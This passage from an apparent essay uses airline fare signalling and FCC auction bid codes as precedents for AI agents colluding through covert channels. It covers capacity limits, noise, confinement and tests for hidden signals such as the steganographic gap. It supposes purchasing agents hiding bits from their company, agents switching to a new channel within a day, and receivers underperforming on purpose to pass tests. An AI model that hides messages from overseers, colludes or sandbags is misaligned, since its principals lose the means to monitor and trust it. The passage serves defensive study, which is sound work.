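American Airlines' lawyer asked the government whether the settlement still allowed a list of practices. In one, an airline raises fares on a Friday and withdraws the increase on Sunday if its rivals have not matched it. In another, an airline responds to a rival's $101 fare on one of its important routes by offering a $101 fare on a route important to the rival. The government confirmed that the settlement allowed both, because customers could actually buy the fares. In the first practice, the airline would risk losing customers for at least 24 hours.

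The settlement therefore replaced a free signal with a costly one. The cost was probably small, since an airline could choose a quiet weekend and withdraw the increase after a day or two. The cost may also have made a proposed increase more believable, just as a charge can help agents who distrust each other.

### Fares after the settlement

*Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compared markets the case was more likely to affect with those it was less likely to affect, which helps separate the effect of the case from industry-wide changes, such as fuel prices. Fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller concluded that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion.

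Stronger demand is unlikely to explain the higher fares, because it would normally have raised ticket sales, which fell. Miller also looked at *multimarket contact*, the extent to which the same airlines compete on many routes. Such contact makes it easier for an airline to punish a rival's price cut on one route by cutting its own price on another, as American did to Delta. The importance of this contact declined and then recovered, which suggests that airlines could again deter each other's price cuts, even without the banned fields.

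The order of events suggests that the legal threat did more to lower fares than the removal of the fields did. Fares fell during the government's investigation, before the settlement bound most of the airlines, and rose after the settlement had banned the fields. By then the airlines also had a written account of which practices the government would leave alone, so they had less reason to be cautious.

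The evidence does not completely separate the effect of the threat of government action from the effect of losing ticket dates as a signal. Some airlines may have stopped using ticket dates as soon as the government began to investigate, so the early fall in fares may reflect both. Fares might also have risen further without the ban. But if ticket dates had been essential to collusion, fares should have stayed down once the dates were gone.

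According to the government, at least one airline later turned to another field, travel dates. In 2002, American changed the purchase requirements on some fares. Fox News reported the government's claim that American had applied stricter advance-purchase rules only to future travel dates, which reduced its risk. The settlement had not restricted travel dates because passengers need them, though the government had foreseen that airlines might use them to coordinate. The Department of Justice took American to court on August 6, 2004, four days before the ten-year settlement was to expire.

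The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* reports that American Airlines agreed to pay $3 million and to stop using travel dates when starting or matching fare increases. The airline called the matter a technical dispute and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*.

### Licence numbers in the last digits of bids

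From August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC auctioned 1,479 licences to use radio frequencies, three in each of 493 local markets. Firms bid in rounds on many licences at once and could see who had made each bid. The auction ended when a round passed without a new bid on any licence.

Bidders typed their bids in whole dollars, and each market had a number, so a firm could name a market in the last three digits of a bid, much as the program in Lampson's example could hide data in the cents of a bill. Three digits can carry almost 10 bits, more than the roughly 8.9 needed to name one of 493 markets. Choosing these digits changes a $300,000 bid by at most a third of one per cent.

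Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe a contest between the firms USWest and McLeod for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. After the two had outbid each other there for several rounds, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the high bid at $287,000. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more to take Waterloo back. When McLeod bid on Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's licences. McLeod then stopped bidding on Rochester, and USWest won it.

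Cramton and Schwartz searched the auction's 23,157 bids for similar episodes. They looked for cases where a firm had just lost a contested licence and then bid on another licence that its rival held, despite having shown no recent interest in it. A program found 559 candidates, and closer inspection left 37 bouts of retaliation.

| Type of retaliation | Bouts | Bouts in which the firm won the licence it wanted |
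|---|---|---|
| With a market number in the bid | 23 | 12 |
| Without a market number | 14 | 7 |

Threats succeeded about half the time with or without the digits, so the digits may have added little. But there were few cases, and Cramton and Schwartz demanded stronger evidence when a bid had no market number. They left out some cases in which the rival gave way at once, so they may have undercounted successful threats without digits.

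Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On two of the three groups of licences, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. After adjustment for differences between markets and for one firm that paid unusually high prices, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41, a discount of about 31 per cent. On the third group, which the FCC had reserved for smaller firms and where competition was stronger, signallers and other bidders paid almost the same average price, although the adjusted figures still show a discount of about 16 per cent for signallers.

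A direct estimate of the damage is much smaller. Cramton and Schwartz predicted what the licences that firms won through signalling would have sold for without it, and found a loss of $12 million to $18 million in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They think this misses most of the harm, because firms signalled where competition was fiercest, and the threat of retaliation may have kept prices low in markets where nobody had to signal. That is plausible, but the six firms may also have paid less for other reasons, such as choosing more carefully which licences to pursue.

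### A fixed menu and hidden names

The FCC's first remedy, used from its sixteenth auction onward, was to have bidders choose an amount from a short list instead of typing one. With nine choices, as in several later auctions, the amount of a bid can carry at most 3.2 bits of information. The list also prevented costly typing errors, since several firms had accidentally added a zero and bid ten times what they intended.

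The menu prevented firms from writing a market number in a bid, but they could still choose which licence to bid on. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives an example from 2006. T-Mobile had held the high bid on Hawaii for more than sixty rounds when a smaller firm, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In the next round, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier held the high bid. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again. T-Mobile made no other bid on Columbia in the auction.

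That auction had 1,122 licences, so the choice of where to bid could in theory carry about 10 bits, as many as the three digits could. But the signal was more expensive, because T-Mobile could have ended up paying for a licence it did not want.

The second remedy was to hide the bidders' names. The FCC had considered this for the 2006 auction but planned to keep the names public if its measure of competition reached 3. It reached 3.04, so the names stayed public. In 2008 the FCC showed only the highest bid on each licence until the auction ended. MetroPCS objected that small firms relied on the names to reassure lenders about what a licence was worth, and Cramton, writing for AT&T, argued that hiding them would make the auction less efficient.

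Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions. They counted *jump bids*, which exceeded the minimum by more than 5 per cent and can intimidate rivals. For the last two auctions they also looked for retaliation.

| | 1995–96 | 2000–01 | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names hidden | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bids at exactly the minimum | 51.3% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.97% |
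| Jump bids | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Bouts of apparent retaliation, strictest test | – | – | 38 | 17 |

The first two measures partly reflect what the rules allowed. In 1995–96, about 44 per cent of bids exceeded the minimum by 5 per cent or less, a range that includes most bids with freely chosen last digits. The menu removed nearly all of these bids, whether or not they were signals. In 2008 the menu offered at most three amounts, so firms had little opportunity to make jump bids.

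The fall in retaliation is better evidence, especially since firms placed more than twice as many bids in 2008 as in 2006. Apparent retaliation fell from 2.3 to 0.5 bouts per thousand bids. Under the loosest test, however, the number of bouts fell only from 317 to 275. Firms in 2008 could not see whom they were punishing, so many of that year's bouts were probably coincidences, and the 2006 count would have included coincidences too.

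Bajari and Yeo conclude that the new rules limited collusion, but they stress that they cannot test this directly because the four auctions differed in the licences on offer, the size of the bidders and the minimum opening prices. They also did not study whether prices rose, so the auction evidence covers signalling but not its effect on government revenue.

### Honest use, displacement and the law

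The last digits of a bid had almost no honest use. Cramton and Schwartz found 1,551 bids ending in 1, and thought most were attempts to beat a rival's bid by a dollar, a difference that matters little to the seller. The FCC could therefore remove the digits completely by changing its software. Ticket dates were sometimes useful to travellers, so the airline settlement needed exceptions, and the airlines had to keep records showing that they had used the exceptions properly. Each exception left some room for signalling and for disputes about what the rules meant.

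In both cases, firms could still signal through the transaction itself. An airline could raise or cut a real fare, and a bidder could bid on a rival's licence. No regulator could remove these choices without ending the market. The purchasing agents have a similar choice when two suppliers tie, but the company can remove it by picking between them at random.

The auctions also show that caution can change how bidders signal before any rule does. AT&T put a market number in a bid early in the 1996 auction, then retaliated three more times without one. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that a firm like AT&T had much to lose from attracting the FCC's attention. If so, the legal threat led AT&T to signal less obviously while it could still use the digits. Market numbers later disappeared whether or not bidders were cautious, because the bid menu made them impossible.

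### Why AI agents may respond differently

A regulator can study a market for years before changing the rules, but a company may have only hours to notice that its agents have switched to another field. The airlines filed fare changes about once a day, and some of their negotiations took weeks. The 1996 auction lasted 275 rounds over about five months. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were exchanging messages by a new route within about a day of returning to the package store.

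The airline case also involved far fewer participants. There were eight airlines, and a price increase could fail if one large airline refused to join. About 1,200 agents used the main board in the package store, and they did not all have to agree for one to benefit from an answer another had posted. Adding agents does not necessarily make coordination harder when they are sharing information rather than holding up a price.

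Airlines had different hubs and costs, so they needed a channel wide enough to propose and trade fare increases across many routes. Copies of one model may have little to bargain over, and the purchasing agents need only one bit per order. Removing fields may therefore hamper the agents less than it did the airlines, whose fares rose again even after the fields were removed.

Fear of prosecution probably explains much of the fall in fares during the investigation. That fear has no direct equivalent for AI agents, and the penalties a company can impose instead do not always change their behaviour.

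Unlike the Justice Department, which could not hide fares from airlines while showing them to the public, the company can stop its agents from reading each other's entries or, as the FCC did, hide who wrote them. Hiding names would be useless with only two purchasing agents, since each could tell that the other had written every entry that was not its own. With fifty, an agent could much less easily pick out its partner's entries, unless the partner used one of the remaining free choices to identify itself.

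## What the remaining capacity can still do, and how to measure it

The gateway cut the order log from 210 covert bits a day to 20, which is still enough for the scheme with the first quotes. To judge whether 20 bits a day is safe, the company has to know what its agents could do with that capacity and whether they are doing it.

### Spending one bit on the right fact

Schroeder de Witt calls the general form of this difficulty the *strategic confinement problem*. In Lampson's billing example, a program that can leak only a few bits has no particular reason to choose the ones that would hurt the customer most. It might leak an arbitrary fragment of a credit file, while a strategic agent would send the credit score. If the receiver also considers the score the important fact, the channel has to carry only the score, with no explanation of what it is.

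Suppose the company switches off its price check for maintenance on one day in 20, and only the first purchasing agent can see the calendar. The entropy of this yes-or-no fact is

−(0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits,

so it fits easily in one priority code. If the second agent learns the answer, it can overpay on all 20 of that day's orders without being caught. With 200 orders a day, the same bit could do ten times the damage.

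Schroeder de Witt accepts the classical limits on what a channel can carry. He argues that they limit harm only if the principal can also establish at least one of three facts:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

The company can't count on the first two, especially if both agents are copies of one model. To meet the last, it would have to cut the log below 0.29 bits for each day's answer, but a single entry carries a full bit. Hiding the maintenance calendar from the first agent would be easier, because that agent would then have nothing to report.

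Schroeder de Witt concedes that ordinary capacity limits work when the harm is spread over many bits. For example, the gateway protects the company's one-megabyte design file well, because leaking it at 20 bits a day would take more than a thousand years.

Schroeder de Witt argues that what matters is how the agents choose what to keep, in reply to the possible objection that this is only data compression, which information theory has always allowed for. He acknowledges that earlier work had measured leaks by their usefulness to an adversary, and presents his note as a new reading of confinement, not a new theory of communication. He cites experiments in which language models settled on the same option without talking, as evidence that agents share a sense of what stands out. The experiments support that step of the argument, but they do not show that agents would pick the fact that hurts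 their principal most, since agents may care only about the fact that helps them most.

A limit on bits restricts the factor by which a signal can increase agents' expected gain. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines leakage as the logarithm of the ratio of the adversary's expected gain after seeing the channel's output to its expected gain before. Whatever the adversary wants or already believes, the leakage cannot exceed a ceiling called the *min-capacity*. For an error-free choice between two codes, the ceiling is one bit, so the signal can at most double the expected gain. The scheme with the first quotes reaches this limit, because a reliable code raises the pair's average from $5 to $10 an order.

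The ceiling assumes that gains are never negative, so it can fail when a wrong guess causes a loss. Suppose the second agent gains $200 by skipping its searches on a maintenance day and loses $100 by skipping them on any other day. Without a signal, it never takes the risk and gains nothing. With a signal, it gains an average of $10 a day, which is more than any multiple of its gain without one.

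### Short messages and official limits

Security researchers noticed decades ago that a channel's capacity can be a poor guide to its danger. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel that sends its first bit in one clock tick, its second in two, its third in four, and so on. Each bit takes twice as long as the one before, so the long-run rate falls to zero and the channel has zero capacity. Yet its first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks.

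Moskowitz and Kang proposed a *small message criterion* for use alongside capacity. It sets the accuracy the designer will tolerate for a short message of a given length sent in a given time. The company might decide, for example, that no one-bit message should get through within a day with more than 75 per cent accuracy.

The criterion also helps set budgets. Metere's filter keeps an allowance of covert bits for each destination, which refills at a fixed rate. A slow refill limits long leaks, but agents can use a saved-up allowance all at once, so the maximum balance has to be small too.

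Official guidance has mostly set limits in bits per second. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, calls a channel's rate high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The table compares the guideline's thresholds with the order log.

| Rate in bits per second | What it represents |
|---|---|
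| 100 | "High" above this rate |
| 1 | Acceptable in most settings below this rate |
| 0.1 | The system should be able to audit the channel above this rate |
| 0.0024 | The order log with all four free choices |
| 0.0002 | The order log after the gateway |

Even before the company restricted the log, its rate was about one-fortieth of the guideline's lowest threshold. But the guideline was written for classified files, and a rate too low to matter for leaking a file can still be more than enough to communicate a decision.

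The National Computer Security Center later wrote that no specific policy justified the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits a second, and that acceptable rates depend on the application. In one of its examples, a system stores 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits a second would leak 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, which the Center considered a negligible threat. In another example, a system protects a 64-bit encryption key that is used for eight hours. The key would leak in under 11 minutes at 0.1 bits a second, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits a second, at which leaking the key would take longer than eight hours. Even at that rate, a yes-or-no answer would take only about eight minutes to send.

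The guide also notes that the capacities of parallel channels add up, though the criteria did not require anyone to total them. Fifty purchasing agents that each make 20 entries a day, with one free bit per entry, would together have 1,000 bits a day.

CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces a control from the US government's current security catalogue under which organisations look for potential covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The control is not in the catalogue's low, moderate or high baseline, and it sets no numerical limit, so the company would have to derive one from the facts it wants to protect.

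### What noise buys

Moskowitz and Kang's formula for capacity per unit of time divides the information that gets through by the average time it takes to send. A designer can therefore lower capacity by adding delay or by adding noise. Suppose the gateway adds noise by flipping the priority code at random in the copy that the other purchasing agent reads, while the warehouse sees the true code. If it flips 44 per cent of the codes, the capacity of each entry falls from one bit to

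1 − h(0.44) ≈ 0.01 bits,

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice. That is a cut of 99 per cent. But if the log grew to 100 entries a day, the agents could still send about one bit a day. At the present 20 entries, they could send one about every five days.

The simplest way to use such a channel is to send the same answer repeatedly and have the receiver accept whichever answer arrives most often. The table shows how often the receiver would be right about a claim that is equally likely to be true or false.

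| Entries repeating the answer | Days at 20 entries a day | Receiver is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 56% |
| 20 | 1 | 70% |
| 100 | 5 | 89% |
| 400 | 20 | 99% |

Noise therefore mainly slows the message, which helps when the secret is useful only for a limited time. If the first agent learns of a maintenance day only one day ahead, it has 20 entries in which to report it. The second agent, which loses money on a false alarm, would act only when at least 15 of the 20 codes indicated maintenance. It would act on about one maintenance day in 15, and its average gain would fall from $10 a day to about 19 cents a day. With 20 days' notice, the first agent could repeat the answer in 400 entries, but it could send nothing else during that time.

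The scheme with the first quotes holds up better. The pair earns $5.60 an order instead of $5 by following a code that is right 56 per cent of the time, so noise that removes 99 per cent of the capacity removes only 88 per cent of the signal's value. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that capacity, a long-run average over many uses, is the wrong measure when an adversary sees only one output or a few. The min-capacity of a single noisy entry is 0.16 bits, which corresponds exactly to the 12 per cent increase from $5 to $5.60.

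Resetting the agents also limits how long they can collect evidence. A fresh copy forgets its tally, but it can count again if it can still read old entries, so the company must hide those too. The gateway must also randomize each code only once and store the result. If it randomized the code again at every reading, an agent could read one entry 400 times and average out the noise.

Noise also makes a channel less useful to honest users. The purchasing agents could no longer rely on the code to see which orders are too urgent to combine for a discount. Moskowitz and Kang describe a more extreme case, a database in which 15 users must all approve each change and one of them can leak information by refusing. If every user refuses at random 10 per cent of the time, the capacity in their model falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest change then needs nearly five attempts on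 average. They preferred a device called the pump, which varies the timing of acknowledgements around their recent average and so keeps normal traffic at about its usual speed.

### Testing for a signal

The calculations so far cover what agents could send, but a tester can estimate what they actually send by training a decoder on their messages, as Tailor did, and measuring its advantage over always guessing the most common answer. This score understates signals about rare facts. Always guessing that the price check is on will be right 95 per cent of the time, so even a perfect signal about maintenance days gives a decoder an advantage of only 0.05.

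A useful signal can also give the decoder zero advantage. Suppose one code appears before every maintenance day and, by chance, before other days that make up 7.5 per cent of all days. Maintenance is 40 per cent likely when the code appears, so the decoder's best guess is still that the check will be on. The second agent, however, gains an average of $2.50 a day by skipping its searches whenever it sees the code. The signal's mutual information is still about 0.17 bits a day.

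A decoder may also fail because it is looking for the wrong fact, has seen too few examples, or lacks something the receiving agent knows. If the agents share a secret key, a well-designed code can look like ordinary variation to any practical decoder without the key. Tailor therefore treats a low score as evidence, not proof. Success is more informative, because if a decoder can reliably read the fact in new messages, those messages must reveal it.

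Estimating mutual information takes many samples. A common shortcut converts the decoder's accuracy *a* into 1 − h(*a*) bits. Metere rejects it because accuracy on a closed channel is rarely exactly 50 per cent in a finite test, so the formula gives a small leak where there is none. He instead estimates mutual information from counts of how often each hidden bit led to each recovered bit, then subtracts a correction for sample size. For yes-or-no signals and N trials, the correction is 1/(2N ln 2) bits. With 100 trials it is 0.007 bits, nearly as much as the 0.01 bits the noisy priority code can carry.

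The company could easily miss that code in a short test, because guessing could plausibly produce 56 right answers out of 100. With 1,000 entries, 56 per cent right would be almost four standard errors above chance.

Metere measured no remaining capacity in any of the text channels he tested when every stage of his filter was active. Under the default settings, where several stages only raise alerts, signals in spacing, punctuation and synonyms got through in full. He tested only encoders he had built, each with a matching decoder, so these results don't rule out other codes.

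Rich channels raise a further statistical problem. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that no method valid for every kind of data can use N samples to guarantee, with high confidence, that mutual information exceeds about 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 1,000 messages, the largest leak a tester could certify is about 27 bits per message, even if long comments carried hundreds. A low certified figure therefore doesn't show that little is leaking. If a field has a short list of permitted values, the company can get the upper limit it needs by counting them, without any sampling.

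Even a signal that a decoder can read may have no effect on the receiver. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) measured this effect in language-model agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. It compared a receiver's accuracy with the real message, with no message, and with a message the sender had produced for a different question. On one set of maths problems, real messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15.0 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from problem-specific content. On an easier set of 100 problems, real messages lowered accuracy by 1.0 point overall, combining a loss of 6.2 points from receiving any such message with a gain of 5.2 from its content.

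The company can run a similar test without knowing the code. It gives a copy of the second purchasing agent some entries with the priority codes swapped at random and records how many quotes the agent collects. If the number of quotes differed consistently between codes, that would show that the agent responds to them, though the company would still have to rule out an honest reason, such as urgency. The test is weaker against agents that can recognise it. Schroeder de Witt similarly argues that auditors can't successfully pose as a partner once agents can verify who sent a message.

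### Comparing the receiver with an outsider

Anwar and colleagues also look at what a message does for its receiver, and compare this with what it does for an equally able outsider who does not know the code. They call the outsider the Sentinel. The tester chooses a task, and U is the average score on it:

help to receiver = U(receiver with message) − U(receiver without message)

help to outsider = U(outsider with message) − U(outsider without message)

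steganographic gap = help to receiver − help to outsider.

Dividing the gap by how much the message helps the receiver gives a normalised gap, which is 0 if the message helps the outsider just as much and 1 if it doesn't help the outsider at all.

For the purchasing agents, the task could be to guess from a log entry whether the first agent made a full search, which the company can check by counting quotes. If the two cases are equally common, a receiver that knows the code improves from 50 to 100 per cent accuracy, and an outsider stays at 50. The gap is 50 percentage points and the normalised gap is 1. With 44 per cent noise, the gap falls to 6 points but the normalised gap is still 1, so the company should look at both measures.

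The measure does not require a sample of innocent messages for comparison, which older detection methods need and which hardly exists for the reasoning of language models. The gap it measures depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much of it there is, so a long hidden message that helps with nothing produces no gap. A single decisive bit can produce a large one, which makes the measure suitable for the strategic confinement problem, where one well-chosen bit is the main worry.

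Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models using hidden codes that the researchers had created. In one experiment, they trained models to track coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. One model learned two codewords, and another learned those two and two more. Each model's reasoning served as a message to itself.

| Receiver | Outsider | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knows four codewords | Knows none | 0.92 |
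| Knows four codewords | Knows two | 0.29 |
| Knows two codewords | Knows none | 0.70 |
| Knows none | The same model | 0.01 |

The outsiders in the second and third rows each lacked two codewords, but the gaps differ widely. The tester therefore has to measure how much an outsider understands rather than infer it from what the outsider was taught. Giving outsiders more time to reason also reduced the gap, because they began to work out the codewords.

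In another experiment, the outsider saw a text with a growing share of its words in a simple cipher. With an outsider of equal ability, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a weaker outsider, the gap was negative when few words were encoded, because that outsider had more to gain from any help. An outsider that is simply worse at reading such texts would cause the opposite error, making innocent messages look coded. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several outsiders, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence of a code.

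The choice of task matters as much. The cipher left numerals unchanged, so when the task was a maths problem, the outsider did about as well as the receiver and the gap stayed near zero. When the task was to tell whether the same kind of text mentioned being evaluated, the gap rose sharply. A company that tested its log only for hidden delivery dates would likewise miss any signalling about the agents' searches. It could start with the facts whose disclosure would harm it most and test for each one.

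A gap of zero can also mean that the signal is easy for everyone to read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The trained model and an untrained outsider both predicted the loan decision from the summaries with about 88 per cent accuracy, so there was no positive gap, even though the summaries were biased. The message board in OpenAI's package store would probably also have scored close to zero, because its messages were in readable English.

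The agents may also try to defeat the test. A receiver that deliberately does badly on the task makes the message look useless and closes the gap between its performance and the outsider's. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than it sounds, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would look suspicious, and one that wanted to match the outsider would have to know the outsider's ability, which the tester can keep secret. The test also works only if the tester can replay the message safely and the hidden information affects the receiver's answers during the test. For example, an agent that stored the date of next month's maintenance and did nothing until then would pass.
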